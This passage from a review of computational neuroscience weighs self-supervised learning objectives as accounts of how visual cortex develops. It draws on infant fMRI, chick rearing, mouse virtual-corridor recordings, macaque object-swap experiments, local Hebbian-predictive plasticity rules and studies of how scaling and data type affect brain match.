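$$\big\| f_2 - \Psi(f_1, \tilde f_2) \big\|^2$$

where $\Psi$ is the network and $\tilde f_2$ is the visible part of the second frame. A frame has 1,024 patches, so about 100 are visible. These are too few to show what the objects look like, and the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. But 100 patches are enough to show how the objects and the camera have moved.

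This is pixel prediction with a squared error, the approach that had worked poorly in PredNet. The visible patches remove much of the uncertainty that makes such predictions blurry. For example, a patch with part of a wing shows which way a bird has turned. In a check on 100 videos, revealing 10% of the patches removed about 90% of the prediction error.

Most self-supervised networks need a classifier trained on labeled examples for each new task. A "zero-shot" model performs a task without training examples for it. Aw and colleagues achieve this by making a small change to the network's input, running the network with and without the change, and comparing the two predictions.

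Researchers can find the outline of a cup, for example, by placing one patch of it slightly to the right in the second frame. The network predicts a frame in which the rest of the cup has also moved right and the table has stayed still, so the pixels that moved together are the cup. Researchers can follow a point from one frame to the next by adding a small tracer to the first frame and finding where it appears in the predicted one. The same tracking gives depth when the two frames are the views from a left and a right eye, because nearer points shift further.

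After training on the 868 hours of BabyView video, the model did about as well as specialised networks trained with labels on several tests:

| Task | Result of the model trained on child video |
|---|---|
| Tracking points in real videos | Competitive with networks trained with labels |
| Tracking points in computer-generated videos | Slightly below networks trained with labels |
| Judging which of two points is further away | Over 90% correct; behind only a network trained with labels on two-eyed views |
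| Separating objects from their surroundings | About equal to one standard family of networks trained with labels, slightly below another |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | Close to 100% in almost every category |

V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA, also scored close to 100% on the last task after its usual training, but not after training on BabyView.

Aw and colleagues then trained the model on 132 hours of recordings from a single child aged 9 to 30 months. Its performance was similar on most tasks. It stayed similar when they presented the clips only once, in order of the child's age, shuffling them only within each day or a shorter period. This is a demanding test because many networks lose what they learned earlier when their training data arrive in order. Children have to learn from ordered experience without this loss.

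The model's success depends on both the objective and how its answers are read out. In one control, the researchers hid 45% of the patches in each frame, keeping the total number of visible patches the same. The features were about equally good for matching points between frames, but comparing predictions worked much worse. Information about motion was spread over many patches, so moving one of them had little clear effect. When they kept the original objective but replaced the readout with a simple comparison of features, the model's performance fell to roughly the level of other self-supervised networks.

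A child would therefore need the readouts as well as the predictor. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built the readouts into the brain as fixed circuits, leaving the predictor to learn from experience. This requires less inborn knowledge than ready-made concepts of objects, but it still requires some, and people wrote these readouts by hand. No one has looked for such circuits in infants.

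The tasks are also very different from those on which models trained on child video had done badly. The model does not learn what kinds of things there are, and Aw and colleagues say that it leaves open how children acquire named categories. Its predictions become blurry when the future is uncertain, and with only two frames it cannot represent a toy that has gone out of sight. The abilities appeared in a definite order during training, with depth first and object outlines last, but Aw and colleagues caution that the order depends partly on how hard each test is. They had no matching data from children to compare it with.

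### The brain match after training on child video

Aw and colleagues also compared the model with the brain, using linear predictivity on human fMRI and macaque recordings. They measured how much each model's best score fell when they replaced its standard training set with BabyView. Averaged over V4 and the higher ventral areas, V-JEPA 2's score fell by 10.4%, while the new model's fell by 2.1% with 170 million weights and by 1.5% with a billion. V-JEPA 2's drop was only 3.4% in V1 but 16.2% in the highest human areas, while the new model's drop was small everywhere.

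A learning objective is a better candidate for what children use if the model's match to the brain drops only a little, rather than a lot, when it is trained on child video instead of its standard data. However, the two models had different standard training sets, and V-JEPA 2 may have dropped more partly because it had gained more from its own. The percentages are also changes relative to each model's own score, so they do not show which model matched the brain better after training on child video.

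During training, the match to V1 approached its ceiling early, while the match to higher areas rose more slowly. Raugel and colleagues found the same order in DINOv3. Infants' visual areas might also mature from the bottom up, though the training results alone don't show this.

### Visual categories at two months

The best data so far for testing that prediction come from *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scanned awake infants with fMRI while pictures grew larger on a screen and nursery rhymes played. After excluding recordings with too much head movement, they had data from 101 infants at about two months, 44 at about nine months, and 17 adults. The 36 pictures showed three examples from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, food and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces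 and scenes, which people may process with specialised mechanisms.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlating the response patterns of different infants and averaging over thousands of pairs of recordings. Data from single infants were very noisy. An infant's pattern at two months was no closer to the same infant's pattern at nine months than to another infant's, so the results describe groups rather than individual infants.

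| Measure | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex: similarity to adults | 0.79 | 0.79 | |
| High-level ventral cortex: similarity to adults | 0.58 | 0.65 | |
| Lateral object cortex: similarity to adults | 0.12 | 0.30 | |
| Ventral cortex: animate and inanimate things separate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Ventral cortex: large and small objects separate | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

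At two months, high-level ventral cortex already responded more similarly to pictures from the same category, and to some extent it separated animate from inanimate things. Infants' looking behaviour does not show the animate distinction until about ten months. The category finding and the results in the last two rows control for size, elongation, colour and compactness, but other visual properties could still be responsible. At every age, responses to rubber ducks grouped with responses to animals, which suggests that the categories depend more on how things look than on what they are.

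The lateral object cortex, on the outer side of the brain, developed much later. In adults it responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. Its response patterns in one half of the two-month-olds had a correlation of only 0.03 with those in the other half, compared with 0.96 in adults. The signal there was about as clean as in early visual cortex, so poor recordings do not explain the low correlation.

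In the simplest bottom-up account of learning, each region builds its features from those of the region before it, so a later region cannot represent categories until the earlier ones have matured. Researchers have often treated the lateral region, which lies behind high-level ventral cortex, as an intermediate stage. But ventral cortex represented categories at two months, while the lateral region showed no sign of them even at nine months. Ventral cortex therefore cannot depend on a mature lateral region for its categories.

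This result rules out a single bottom-up sequence that includes both high-level ventral cortex and the lateral region, but it doesn't rule out every kind of bottom-up learning. Early visual cortex was the most adult-like part of the visual system at two months, as the order in the networks would suggest, and signals can reach high-level ventral cortex without passing through the lateral region. A network with one chain of layers has nothing that corresponds to a late-maturing side branch. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the lateral region may not mature until attention or skill in handling objects develops, since in adults it also represents what things are for.

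### What the infant match leaves open

O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants' responses with three versions of AlexNet: one untrained, one trained with ImageNet labels, and Konkle and Alvarez's version, trained without labels. The untrained network matched early visual cortex better in infants than in adults, but a trained network matched this area better than the untrained one at every age. High-level ventral cortex best matched the deep layers of the trained networks. Training with and without labels gave similar patterns, though some layers of the network trained without labels matched ventral cortex better in infants than in adults.

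The advantage of trained networks shows that infants' brains represent the kind of features a network can learn from images, but not that the infants learned them. Both trained networks learned from more than a million sharp colour photographs, whereas a two-month-old has blurred vision, poor colour vision and little or no experience of objects such as shopping carts. Evolution could have produced similar features, because the animals it acts on live among the same kinds of object.

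Two months is still long enough for a good deal of learning. At ten waking hours a day, the figure Aw and colleagues use, an infant is awake for about 600 hours in that time. This is less than the full BabyView set but several times the single-child set. The children in those videos were older and had better eyesight, so the comparison shows only that lack of time doesn't rule out learning. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open but favour a mixture, in which inborn responses to broad categories make later learning faster.

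Babies born early could help show whether experience builds the categories. At the same age counted from their due date, they have been seeing for longer than full-term babies, so their categories should be more developed if experience is responsible. The study's two-month group included 29 babies born early, and the researchers plan to compare them with the others.

*The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports scene-selective responses in infants aged two to nine months, before they can move around by themselves. The scene regions therefore do not need practice in navigating to develop these responses. However, infants have still spent months being carried through rooms, and a network that learns from images could use that experience.

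### Chicks raised with one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, and researchers can control everything they see, which isn't possible with human infants. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses results from an earlier experiment by Wood, one of its authors. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week Wood measured whether they spent more time near their own object or an unfamiliar one. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range of viewpoints and from 11 new ones.

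Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and collected images from a virtual agent moving around inside. They trained networks on these images alone, using five self-supervised objectives. They then tested how well a simple classifier could distinguish the two objects at viewpoints left out of its training. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% for a variational autoencoder to 82.6% for SimCLR, compared with 50% for chance.

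Part of this performance came from architecture. Untrained convolutional networks scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34. Training with SimCLR raised the 10-layer network's score by 28.8 points, to 88.9%, but raised the 34-layer network's by only 4.2. How much experience appeared to matter therefore depended on the network, and testing only the larger one could have suggested that experience hardly matters.

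The researchers then replaced SimCLR's altered images with frames that were close together in time, a slowness objective like the one applied to toddlers' gaze. A four-layer network's score rose from 52.5%, close to chance, to 77.2%. Transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of space, also learned the task. Nearly all the networks with this objective did better and worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Their scores across the 12 viewpoint ranges correlated with the chicks' average about as well as a typical chick's scores did.

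These results refute the claim that one object in a bare room provides too little information to learn from. They are weaker evidence that the networks learned as chicks do. The classifier had labelled examples of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges, whereas a chick had seen only one object from one range. A version without labels, which measured how badly each object fitted what the network had learned, did favour the familiar object in most cases. But networks trained on adults' head-camera video, which included neither object, scored about as well as those trained in the virtual chamber. The main test therefore depends largely on general features for recognising shapes, which networks can learn from many kinds of visual input.

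The best evidence for learning from closeness in time comes from experiments on chicks, cited by Pandey and colleagues, that altered the animals' experience instead of comparing a network with an already developed brain. The researchers changed how an object moved during the chicks' first week. When it moved too fast, the chicks' memory of it was distorted in the direction of motion. When it moved jerkily, they failed to recognise it from new viewpoints. Slowness objectives predict this kind of failure because they depend on successive views that change little.

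## What mouse and monkey cortex learns without reward

Researchers have changed what chicks see and observed how they behave. Others have made similar changes for mice and monkeys while recording from their cortex. These recordings test learning more directly than comparing a trained network with an adult brain, because an adult's responses depend on its genes, its wiring and everything it has seen, and a match score cannot separate these influences. If one mouse's neurons change after two weeks of seeing one set of pictures, and another mouse's neurons do not change after two weeks of seeing a different set, the pictures must have caused the change. If the change happens without food or water as a reward, the mouse did not need a reward to learn.

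Much of the recent work on learning without reward uses mice. Researchers have also compared networks with adult mouse cortex, which gives some idea of which training objectives are worth considering.

### A small, blurry network for the mouse

Networks that predict primate vision well had predicted mouse vision poorly. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, suspected that these networks suited primates but not mice. Mice have blurry vision and fewer successive stages of visual cortex than primates, and the categories in ImageNet mean little to them.

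Nayebi and colleagues used recordings from the Allen Institute of mice passively viewing 118 natural photographs, each shown 50 times. The main dataset, made with thin multi-electrode probes called Neuropixels, had 1,731 units from six visual areas. They fitted a regression on half the photographs and tested how well it predicted responses to the other half. To choose the type of regression, they first predicted the neurons of one mouse from those of other mice and kept the type that did this best. They also used the accuracy of these mouse-to-mouse predictions as the ceiling for the networks.

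AlexNet, trained with a contrastive objective on images 64 pixels wide, reached 90% of this ceiling. VGG16, the deep network that earlier mouse studies had used, reached 56.27%. It had learned from labels on images 224 pixels wide, so the two networks differ in resolution, architecture and objective. Intermediate versions help to separate the three:

| Network | Image width | Objective | Noise-corrected correlation |
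|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 224 pixels | Labels | 0.260 |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | Labels | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | Contrastive | 0.378 |
| AlexNet | 64 pixels | Labels | 0.373 |
| AlexNet | 64 pixels | Contrastive | 0.413 |

Lower resolution accounts for 0.072 of the total gain of 0.153, or nearly half. The contrastive objective adds 0.046 in VGG16 and 0.040 in AlexNet, between a quarter and a third of the total. The change of architecture accounts for the rest.

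The resolution result fits the mouse's eyesight. A mouse can resolve gratings of at most about half a cycle per degree of visual angle, which corresponds to one pixel per degree, and its V1 covers some 60 to 90 degrees. The role of depth is less clear, because AlexNet and VGG16 also differ in other ways. Among ResNets, which share one basic design, the 101-layer version scored slightly higher than the 18-layer one with either objective. A shallow network is therefore enough for the mouse data, but extra layers do not necessarily lower the score.

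Contrastive training beat training with labels in every architecture that Nayebi and colleagues trained both ways, whereas the two were about equal in the macaque and human studies. Labelled training still did worse when it used the contrastive method's image alterations. But the advantage was only 0.013 in the deepest ResNet, and also 0.013 in AlexNet on a second dataset, made with calcium imaging. In a small network with six parallel branches, a sparse autoencoder scored 0.373, compared with 0.377 for the contrastive method that had done best in AlexNet. Untrained versions of the small networks scored about 0.33, as high as VGG16 trained with labels at the same resolution.

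Nayebi and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning suits the mouse because it produces features that serve many purposes. They gave a simulated rodent a fixed visual system and trained the rest of its network to find rewards in a maze. The simulated rodent collected an average reward of 297 with contrastive features and 262 with features learned from labels. This explanation is reasonable, but it concerns how useful the finished visual code is. The recordings came from adult mice, so they contain no information about how that code arose.

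### Two weeks in a virtual corridor

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded neural activity in mice before and after learning. Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head fixed, while screens around it showed a corridor 4 metres long. Pieces of a large photograph covered the corridor's walls. Two corridors, for example one with leaves and one with circles, appeared in random order. The corridor moved past at the same speed whenever the mouse ran, so all the mice had much the same view.

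One group of thirsty mice could get water in only one of the two corridors, after a sound that played at a random point in each. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation mainly in the corridor with water. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time and heard the same sound, but was not thirsty and got no water. A third group, also unrewarded, ran through corridors with striped walls as a control for the effects of running in virtual reality.

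Calcium imaging gave activity from between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons in each recording, across V1 and many higher visual areas. The main before-and-after comparison used four rewarded mice, nine unrewarded mice and three mice from the striped corridors. For each neuron, the researchers calculated a selectivity index,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are its average responses in the two corridors and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. A neuron counted as selective if $d'$ was at least 0.3 in either direction. This is a low bar. If responses follow a normal distribution, someone guessing the corridor from a single measurement of a neuron with a $d'$ of 0.3 would be right only about 56% of the time. The test is about how many neurons carry a little information, and the researchers found the same pattern with other thresholds.

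Selective neurons became much more common in a group of medial areas in both the rewarded mice (P = 0.007) and the unrewarded ones (P = 0.0003), but not in the mice from the striped corridors (P = 0.32). The overall share of selective neurons in V1 hardly changed. If Zhong and colleagues had recorded only from the rewarded mice, they could easily have attributed the neural changes to the task, because performance improved alongside them. Many earlier studies recorded only from trained animals, so their results are open to the same doubt.

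Mice running down a corridor see the same things in the same order every time, so their neurons could have learned places rather than sights. To check, the researchers covered a new corridor with a different piece of the leaf photograph. Neurons that had fired in a certain order in the first leaf corridor fired in an unrelated order in the new one. The population as a whole still separated leaves from circles, and the rewarded mice licked in the new leaf corridor as if they expected water. These results show that the code is visual, but training did not create the broad separation between leaves and circles, since untrained mice had it too.

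Learning did affect how the cortex distinguished the two leaf corridors. The new one never had water, and after about another week the rewarded mice stopped licking there. Neurons that distinguished the two corridors were more common in their medial areas than in those of untrained mice. The same was true of the unrewarded mice, which had never received water in either corridor. They had no practical reason to tell the two apart, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that the cortex learns from sight alone.

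Many neurons in V1 and the lateral areas responded to the second leaf corridor when it was new, and fewer did as it became familiar, so experience did not simply make every area more selective. The groups were small, and the researchers did not correct their P values for the number of tests. "Unrewarded" means only that the mice got no water. Running may be pleasant for a mouse, and a new sight may arouse it, so chemical signals related to motivation could still have played a part. But these signals would not have distinguished one leaf corridor from the other.

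### A reward signal and a head start

One clear difference between the groups was a signal in the anterior visual areas that only the rewarded mice had. Some neurons there became active in the corridor with water and stopped firing once the water came. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, so it was not a by-product of licking. When the new leaf corridor first appeared, these neurons were also more active on runs when the mouse licked than on runs when it did not. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this signal could help the mouse learn the task itself, while the medial areas provide a good description of what it sees.

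This division of labour may not hold for other tasks. In *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed electrode recordings from 54 mice that had learned to lick when a repeated picture changed. About a fifth of 54,039 units showed a response around the time of reward that was absent when the mouse missed the change or passively viewed the same pictures. These units were in all six areas studied, and a rise in activity before the reward was most common in V1. The mice licked when they earned a reward and not when they missed, so movement may account for part of the signal. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that reward has no effect on V1.

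If unrewarded experience builds a useful code, it should also make later learning faster. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 23 new mice. For ten days, eleven ran through the textured corridors without reward and seven ran through striped corridors, while the other five had no time in virtual reality. All the mice then trained for five days to find water in one of two textured corridors.

The mice that already knew the textures learned faster. They outperformed the mice without pretraining on the first two days (P = 0.005 and 0.006), but all three groups did well by the fifth day. The mice pretrained in striped corridors are the more important comparison because they were equally used to running in virtual reality. The difference from this group was significant only on the second day (P = 0.035). The experiment supports the idea that familiarity with particular images speeds up learning,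 but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

### Swapping objects in front of a monkey

The mouse experiment varied which pictures an animal saw. Earlier experiments on macaques are more informative about the learning rule because they varied only the order of the pictures. They tested the proposal that IT cortex learns to link images that appear close together in time. If it does, swapping one object for another between two glances should make its responses to the two objects harder to tell apart, in a predictable way.

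Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, created such a world with eye movements. An object appeared above or below the point where the monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes towards it. During the eye movement, the researchers always swapped the object for a different one at one position, but never at the other. IT neurons that had preferred one object to the other gradually lost that preference at the swap position, and some reversed it, while the preference at the other position remained.

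This effect could have come from a mechanism specific to eye movements, so Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, repeated the test with object size in two macaques. For each recording site, they chose a preferred object P and a less preferred object N from a set of 96. While the monkey looked straight at one of these objects, the object stayed unchanged for a tenth of a second and then changed size. When the change involved one particular size, P and N were always swapped too. When it involved a second size, the object stayed the same. The monkey saw both sizes equally often.

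After 800 swaps, the preference for P at the swap size had fallen by an average of about 9 spikes per second, from a typical starting preference of about 20. The preference at the control size did not change significantly, so tiredness and overexposure cannot explain the result. The effect kept growing throughout the sessions, which usually lasted two to three hours. It was just as strong when the objects grew, shrank and changed shape smoothly. The change was present even in the first part of the neurons' response, about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is too early for slow feedback from other areas to be the whole cause.

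Li and DiCarlo also found evidence that experience can build a neuron's tolerance for changes in size as well as break it. Some sites preferred P at the medium size but had little preference at the control size, where objects always kept their identity. Normal experience created a preference for P at the control size. This analysis combined the size and position data, but the effect was also present in the size data alone. The monkeys only looked at the objects during exposure, and neither the identity nor the size of an object mattered in the tasks used to measure the neurons' responses. The same process may build tolerance in infants, but these experiments tested only adults.

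### From monkey neurons to human performance

Changes in a few dozen recording sites might not affect what an animal can recognise, so Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, measured recognition in a similar online experiment with 174 people, mostly using pairs of similar faces. Participants saw a medium-sized face followed immediately by a large one. They gradually became worse at telling those faces apart at the large size when the identity changed between the two, and better when it stayed the same. In one group, which saw same-identity pairs first and changed-identity pairs afterwards, performance rose and then fell. Performance showed little or no change for small versions of the same faces and large versions of other faces.

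Jia and colleagues then asked whether the changes in monkey neurons were the right size to explain the changes in people. They simulated 260 IT sites with the statistics of real recordings and gave the simulation a fixed weighted sum for each pair of objects, to stand for the rest of the brain. After each pair of images, the response to the first one moved towards the response to the second:

$$\Delta r_{\text{first}} = \alpha\,(r_{\text{second}} - r_{\text{first}})$$

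An invented example shows how this rule can make a neuron's object preference consistent or inconsistent across sizes. At the medium size, the neuron fires 20 spikes per second to P and 5 to N. At the large size, it fires 10 to either. Normal exposure pairs medium P with large P, in both orders, so the response to large P rises from 10 towards 20. It also pairs medium N with large N, so the response to large N falls towards 5, and the neuron comes to prefer P at the large size too. Swapped exposure pairs medium P with large N, so the response to large N rises instead, and the neuron comes to prefer N at the large size.

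The rate $\alpha$ is the rule's only free parameter, and the researchers set it using only the monkey data. The model then predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes in people quite well, though it slightly overestimated the effect after the longest exposure, where human performance had levelled off. Its predictions were clearly wrong when $\alpha$ was four times larger or smaller.

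This is a demanding test because the researchers did not adjust anything to fit the human learning data. But it assumes that human and monkey IT change at the same rate and that the rest of the brain does not adapt during the two hours. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that errors in several such assumptions could cancel out. The rule also describes only how IT responses change, and the synapses responsible could be in an earlier area.

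### A rule that each synapse could follow

A fuller explanation would give a rule for how synapses change and show that this rule can also learn to recognise objects. Backpropagation is a poor candidate because it sends an error from the top of the network back down through every layer, and researchers have found no clear equivalent in the brain. Contrastive learning raises another difficulty because synapses would have to switch between making responses more similar and making them more different, depending on whether two successive images were related.

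Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, proposed a local rule, meaning one that uses only signals available at the neuron itself. Let $x_j$ be the activity arriving at a synapse, $z$ the activity of the receiving neuron, $\bar z$ its recent average and $\sigma_z^2$ its recent variance. The weight of the synapse changes at the rate

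$$\frac{dW_j}{dt} = \eta\,x_j\,f'(a)\left[-\frac{dz}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_z^2}\,(z - \bar z)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms in the brackets, and $f'(a)$ is how steeply the neuron's output rises with its total input $a$.

The first term in the brackets opposes change. If the neuron's activity is rising, the term weakens the active synapses, so the neuron will respond more steadily to the same sequence next time. Halvagal and Zenke call this term predictive, but it predicts only that activity will stay the same, which makes it a form of slowness. By itself, the term would lead to collapse.

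The second term is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens synapses that are active when the neuron is active, which here means firing more than its average. When the neuron fires less than average, the term weakens those synapses, so the neuron's responses spread out on either side of the average. Dividing by the variance makes this effect strong when the responses hardly vary and weak when they vary a lot.

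Suppose the average is 5 and $\lambda$ is 1. A neuron with a variance of 4 jumps from 6 to 8 in one time step. The first term is −2 and the second is 3/4, so the active synapses weaken. Another neuron has nearly collapsed, with a variance of 0.1, and moves from 5 to 5.2. Its first term is −0.2 and its second is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the synapses strengthen and the neuron starts to vary again.

In a deep network, every layer applies this rule to its own activity and needs no error signal from the layers above. The network also needs a mechanism to stop neurons in the same layer from all learning the same thing, which inhibitory neurons could provide. Halvagal and Zenke trained such a network on pairs of altered photographs, which stood in for successive views of an object. A simple classifier using the network's output then sorted pictures into ten categories with 63.2% accuracy, compared with 31.6%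 using the raw pixels. Removing the predictive term cut the accuracy to 27.0%, while training the whole network by backpropagation on the same objective raised it to 72.5%.

The rule reproduces the main results of the 2008 monkey experiment. Halvagal and Zenke showed a trained network objects that changed identity at one position. Its units lost their preference at that position but kept it at the other, and their preferences among objects left out of the swaps did not change. As in the monkeys, the response to P fell and the response to N rose. A version with spiking neurons also reproduced a well-known property of real synapses, which usually strengthen if the input fires just before the receiving neuron and weaken if it fires just after. The simulations match the pattern of the biological results but not their exact magnitude. Halvagal and Zenke did not simulate the experiments on size,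 and the rule does not by itself explain why the changes in mice were concentrated in medial areas.

Other researchers are still developing local learning rules. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes a system in which a local rule sets every learned weight in the visual representation. The system learns without labels, although its designers used labelled test results to choose some of its settings. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised training lowered networks' match to early visual cortex, and that backpropagation lowered it most and local rules least. This is weak evidence that the brain uses local rules, because untrained networks often match V1 well, and a rule that changes a network less would preserve more of that initial match.

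### From learning without reward to an objective

The recordings from mice show that adult visual cortex can learn to distinguish images without a water reward. Nearly every unsupervised objective is compatible with this result. A sparse code would devote resources to textures that have become common. A contrastive objective would separate one leaf corridor from the other. An objective based on slowness or prediction could do the same, since successive views usually come from the same corridor. Zhong and colleagues leave the comparison with particular models to future work.

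The swap experiments narrow the choice further. In the size experiment, the monkeys saw P and N equally often at both sizes, and only the order differed. An objective that treats each image separately, such as sparse coding or an autoencoder for still photographs, gives no reason to expect order to matter. The same is true of a contrastive network trained on artificially altered photographs, like the one that best matched the mouse, but order would matter if the network's two views were successive moments.

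Slowness predicts the result most directly, because it makes the responses to successive images more alike. Learning to predict the next image doesn't necessarily do this. Because the swap was consistent, a network with a separate predictor, like V-JEPA, could in principle learn that a large N follows a medium-sized P without making its representations of the two more alike, as the monkeys' neurons did. None of these studies ran such a network through the experiment, so this idea still needs to be tested.

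When Li and DiCarlo showed swapped pairs in only one order, the response to the second image changed more than the response to the first. This asymmetry was only just significant (P = 0.038, from 31 sites). The rule of Halvagal and Zenke, as written, produces it because the rule adjusts the synapses that are active at the present moment. The rule of Jia and colleagues changes the response to the first image instead, but this made little difference to their fit because the main monkey experiment had used both orders. The asymmetry concerns the mechanism at the synapse more than the objective, since slow feature analysis penalises the difference between two successive responses whichever one changes.

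A stronger test would compare how networks and neurons change during learning. Researchers could train networks with different objectives on the corridor videos that the mice saw, then check which network's units change in the same way as the neurons in each area. The unrewarded mice would suit this test best, because the networks' training would leave out little of what those mice experienced.

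## Varying the training data, the network and the objective separately

The case for any one objective rests mostly on matches between trained networks and adult brains until researchers compare networks and neurons during learning. Rankings of ready-made networks are weak evidence for an objective because the networks differ in several ways at once. In the comparison by Höfling and colleagues, the networks that best matched human visual cortex included V-JEPA 2, two versions of CLIP and VGG-Transformer. These differ in training data, objective and architecture, so the ranking can't show which of the three explains the match.

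### Matched pairs of networks

To isolate one factor, researchers compare two networks that differ only in that factor. Suppose a transformer trained without labels on a billion images scores 0.50, and a convolutional network trained with labels on a million images scores 0.45. The gap could come from any of the three differences. Training the convolutional network on the same million images without labels would test the effect of the objective alone. A score of 0.45 would mean the objective made no difference under those conditions, while a score of 0.50 would mean it could account for the whole gap.

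The effect of one factor can depend on another, so a result may hold only under the conditions tested. In the chick simulations of Pandey and colleagues, for example, the same training helped a shallow network much more than a deep one.

*What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021) compared 72 networks with fMRI responses in 16 regions of the human visual system. Even removing convolution, as transformers do, had very little effect on the match. The training task had a clear effect, and networks trained to categorise images or trained by self-supervision matched the responses relatively well. A larger study, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), used matched pairs of networks and found that the training images mattered more consistently than either architecture or objective. The two results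 are compatible if changing the objective matters mainly when one of the objectives is poor, and makes little difference when both are reasonably good.

*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* trained the same network design, ResNet-50, to categorise general photographs, scenes or faces. It reports that networks trained on the broad image sets predicted the brain's face, body and place regions better than those trained on faces alone. Unlike the similar comparison by Prince and colleagues, this one trained every network with labels, so the images are the more likely cause of the difference.

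Training images can vary in resolution as well as subject. Nayebi and colleagues improved their models' match to mouse vision more by lowering the resolution of the images than by changing the objective.

### How much data, and how large a network

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, varied the quantity of training in more than 600 networks. They scored the networks by linear predictivity on eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from macaques and human fMRI, MEG and EEG (electrodes on the scalp). They then fitted curves of the form

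$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the brain score and $X$ is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computing. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the scores, and $E$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. If $\alpha$ were 0.3 and the $10^{\lambda}$ term were negligible, each tenfold increase in $X$ would halve the remaining distance to $E$. A network 0.10 short of the plateau with a million images would be 0.05 short with ten million and 0.025 short with a hundred million.

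The scores levelled off in this way for every type of recording. Adding images helped more than adding weights, and extra weights stopped helping sooner.

Architecture mattered most when training data were scarce. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled loosely on the ventral stream, scored well after very little training, while transformers scored lower. With more data the gap narrowed, and some transformers scored higher than CORnet-S. Gokce and colleagues also checked their fitted curves against networks left out of the fitting, some trained with other objectives. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

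This convergence makes it hard to learn anything about objectives from large, well-trained networks. Comparing networks trained on little data may be more informative, because their scores still differ. Such training may also be closer to a young animal's situation, though a child's video and a sorted collection of photographs are hard to compare image for image.

### Photographs, satellite images and cells

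Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3 models from scratch with the same objective, changing the size of the network, the length of training or the type of image. They compared the models with the fMRI and MEG recordings described earlier. DINOv3 needs no labels, so it can learn from images that nobody has sorted by object.

Size had a reliable but small effect on the average correlation with fMRI responses:

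| Network | Weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in weights raised the score by 0.011. Training had a larger effect, tripling the 7-billion-weight network's score to 0.09. That score is lower than the smallest network's in the table, so the two sets of figures are probably not directly comparable. The extra weights helped mainly in higher regions, such as Brodmann area 45 in the frontal lobe, and made little difference in V1 and V2.

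To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-weight network for the same number of steps on 10 million images each. One copy got photographs from the web and from streets, another got satellite images, and the third got microscope images of fluorescent cells. Training improved all three networks' match to the brain. Human vision did not evolve to process images of stained cells, so some of what the networks learned must be common to very different kinds of image. Photographs still gave significantly higher scores than the other two types, in V1 as well as in the frontal lobe.

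Since the architecture, objective and number of images were the same, the difference must come from the images. Its implications for human development are less clear. The people in the scanner were looking at ordinary photographs, and a network trained on photographs has an obvious advantage in describing other photographs. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), a revised version of the study, raises this possibility and suggests recording people's responses to other kinds of image. It is also uncertain whether the network benefited from the objects in the photographs or from simpler properties such as natural colours and textures.

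### The order in which areas are matched

Raugel and colleagues also followed the match during training of the 7-billion-weight network. For each region, they recorded the half time, the point in training at which the score reached half its final value. V1 and V2 had the shortest half times and prefrontal regions the longest. Across regions, half time had a correlation of 0.91 with distance from V1.

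Three measures of the match also developed at different speeds. The ordinary correlation with fMRI reached half its final value after about 2% of training. A temporal score, which measures whether deeper layers match later brain activity, reached that point after 0.7%, and a spatial score, which measures whether deeper layers match regions further from V1, after 4%. The spatial and temporal scores were both negative before training, so the correspondence between the network's depth and the brain's hierarchy came from learning rather than from stacking layers.

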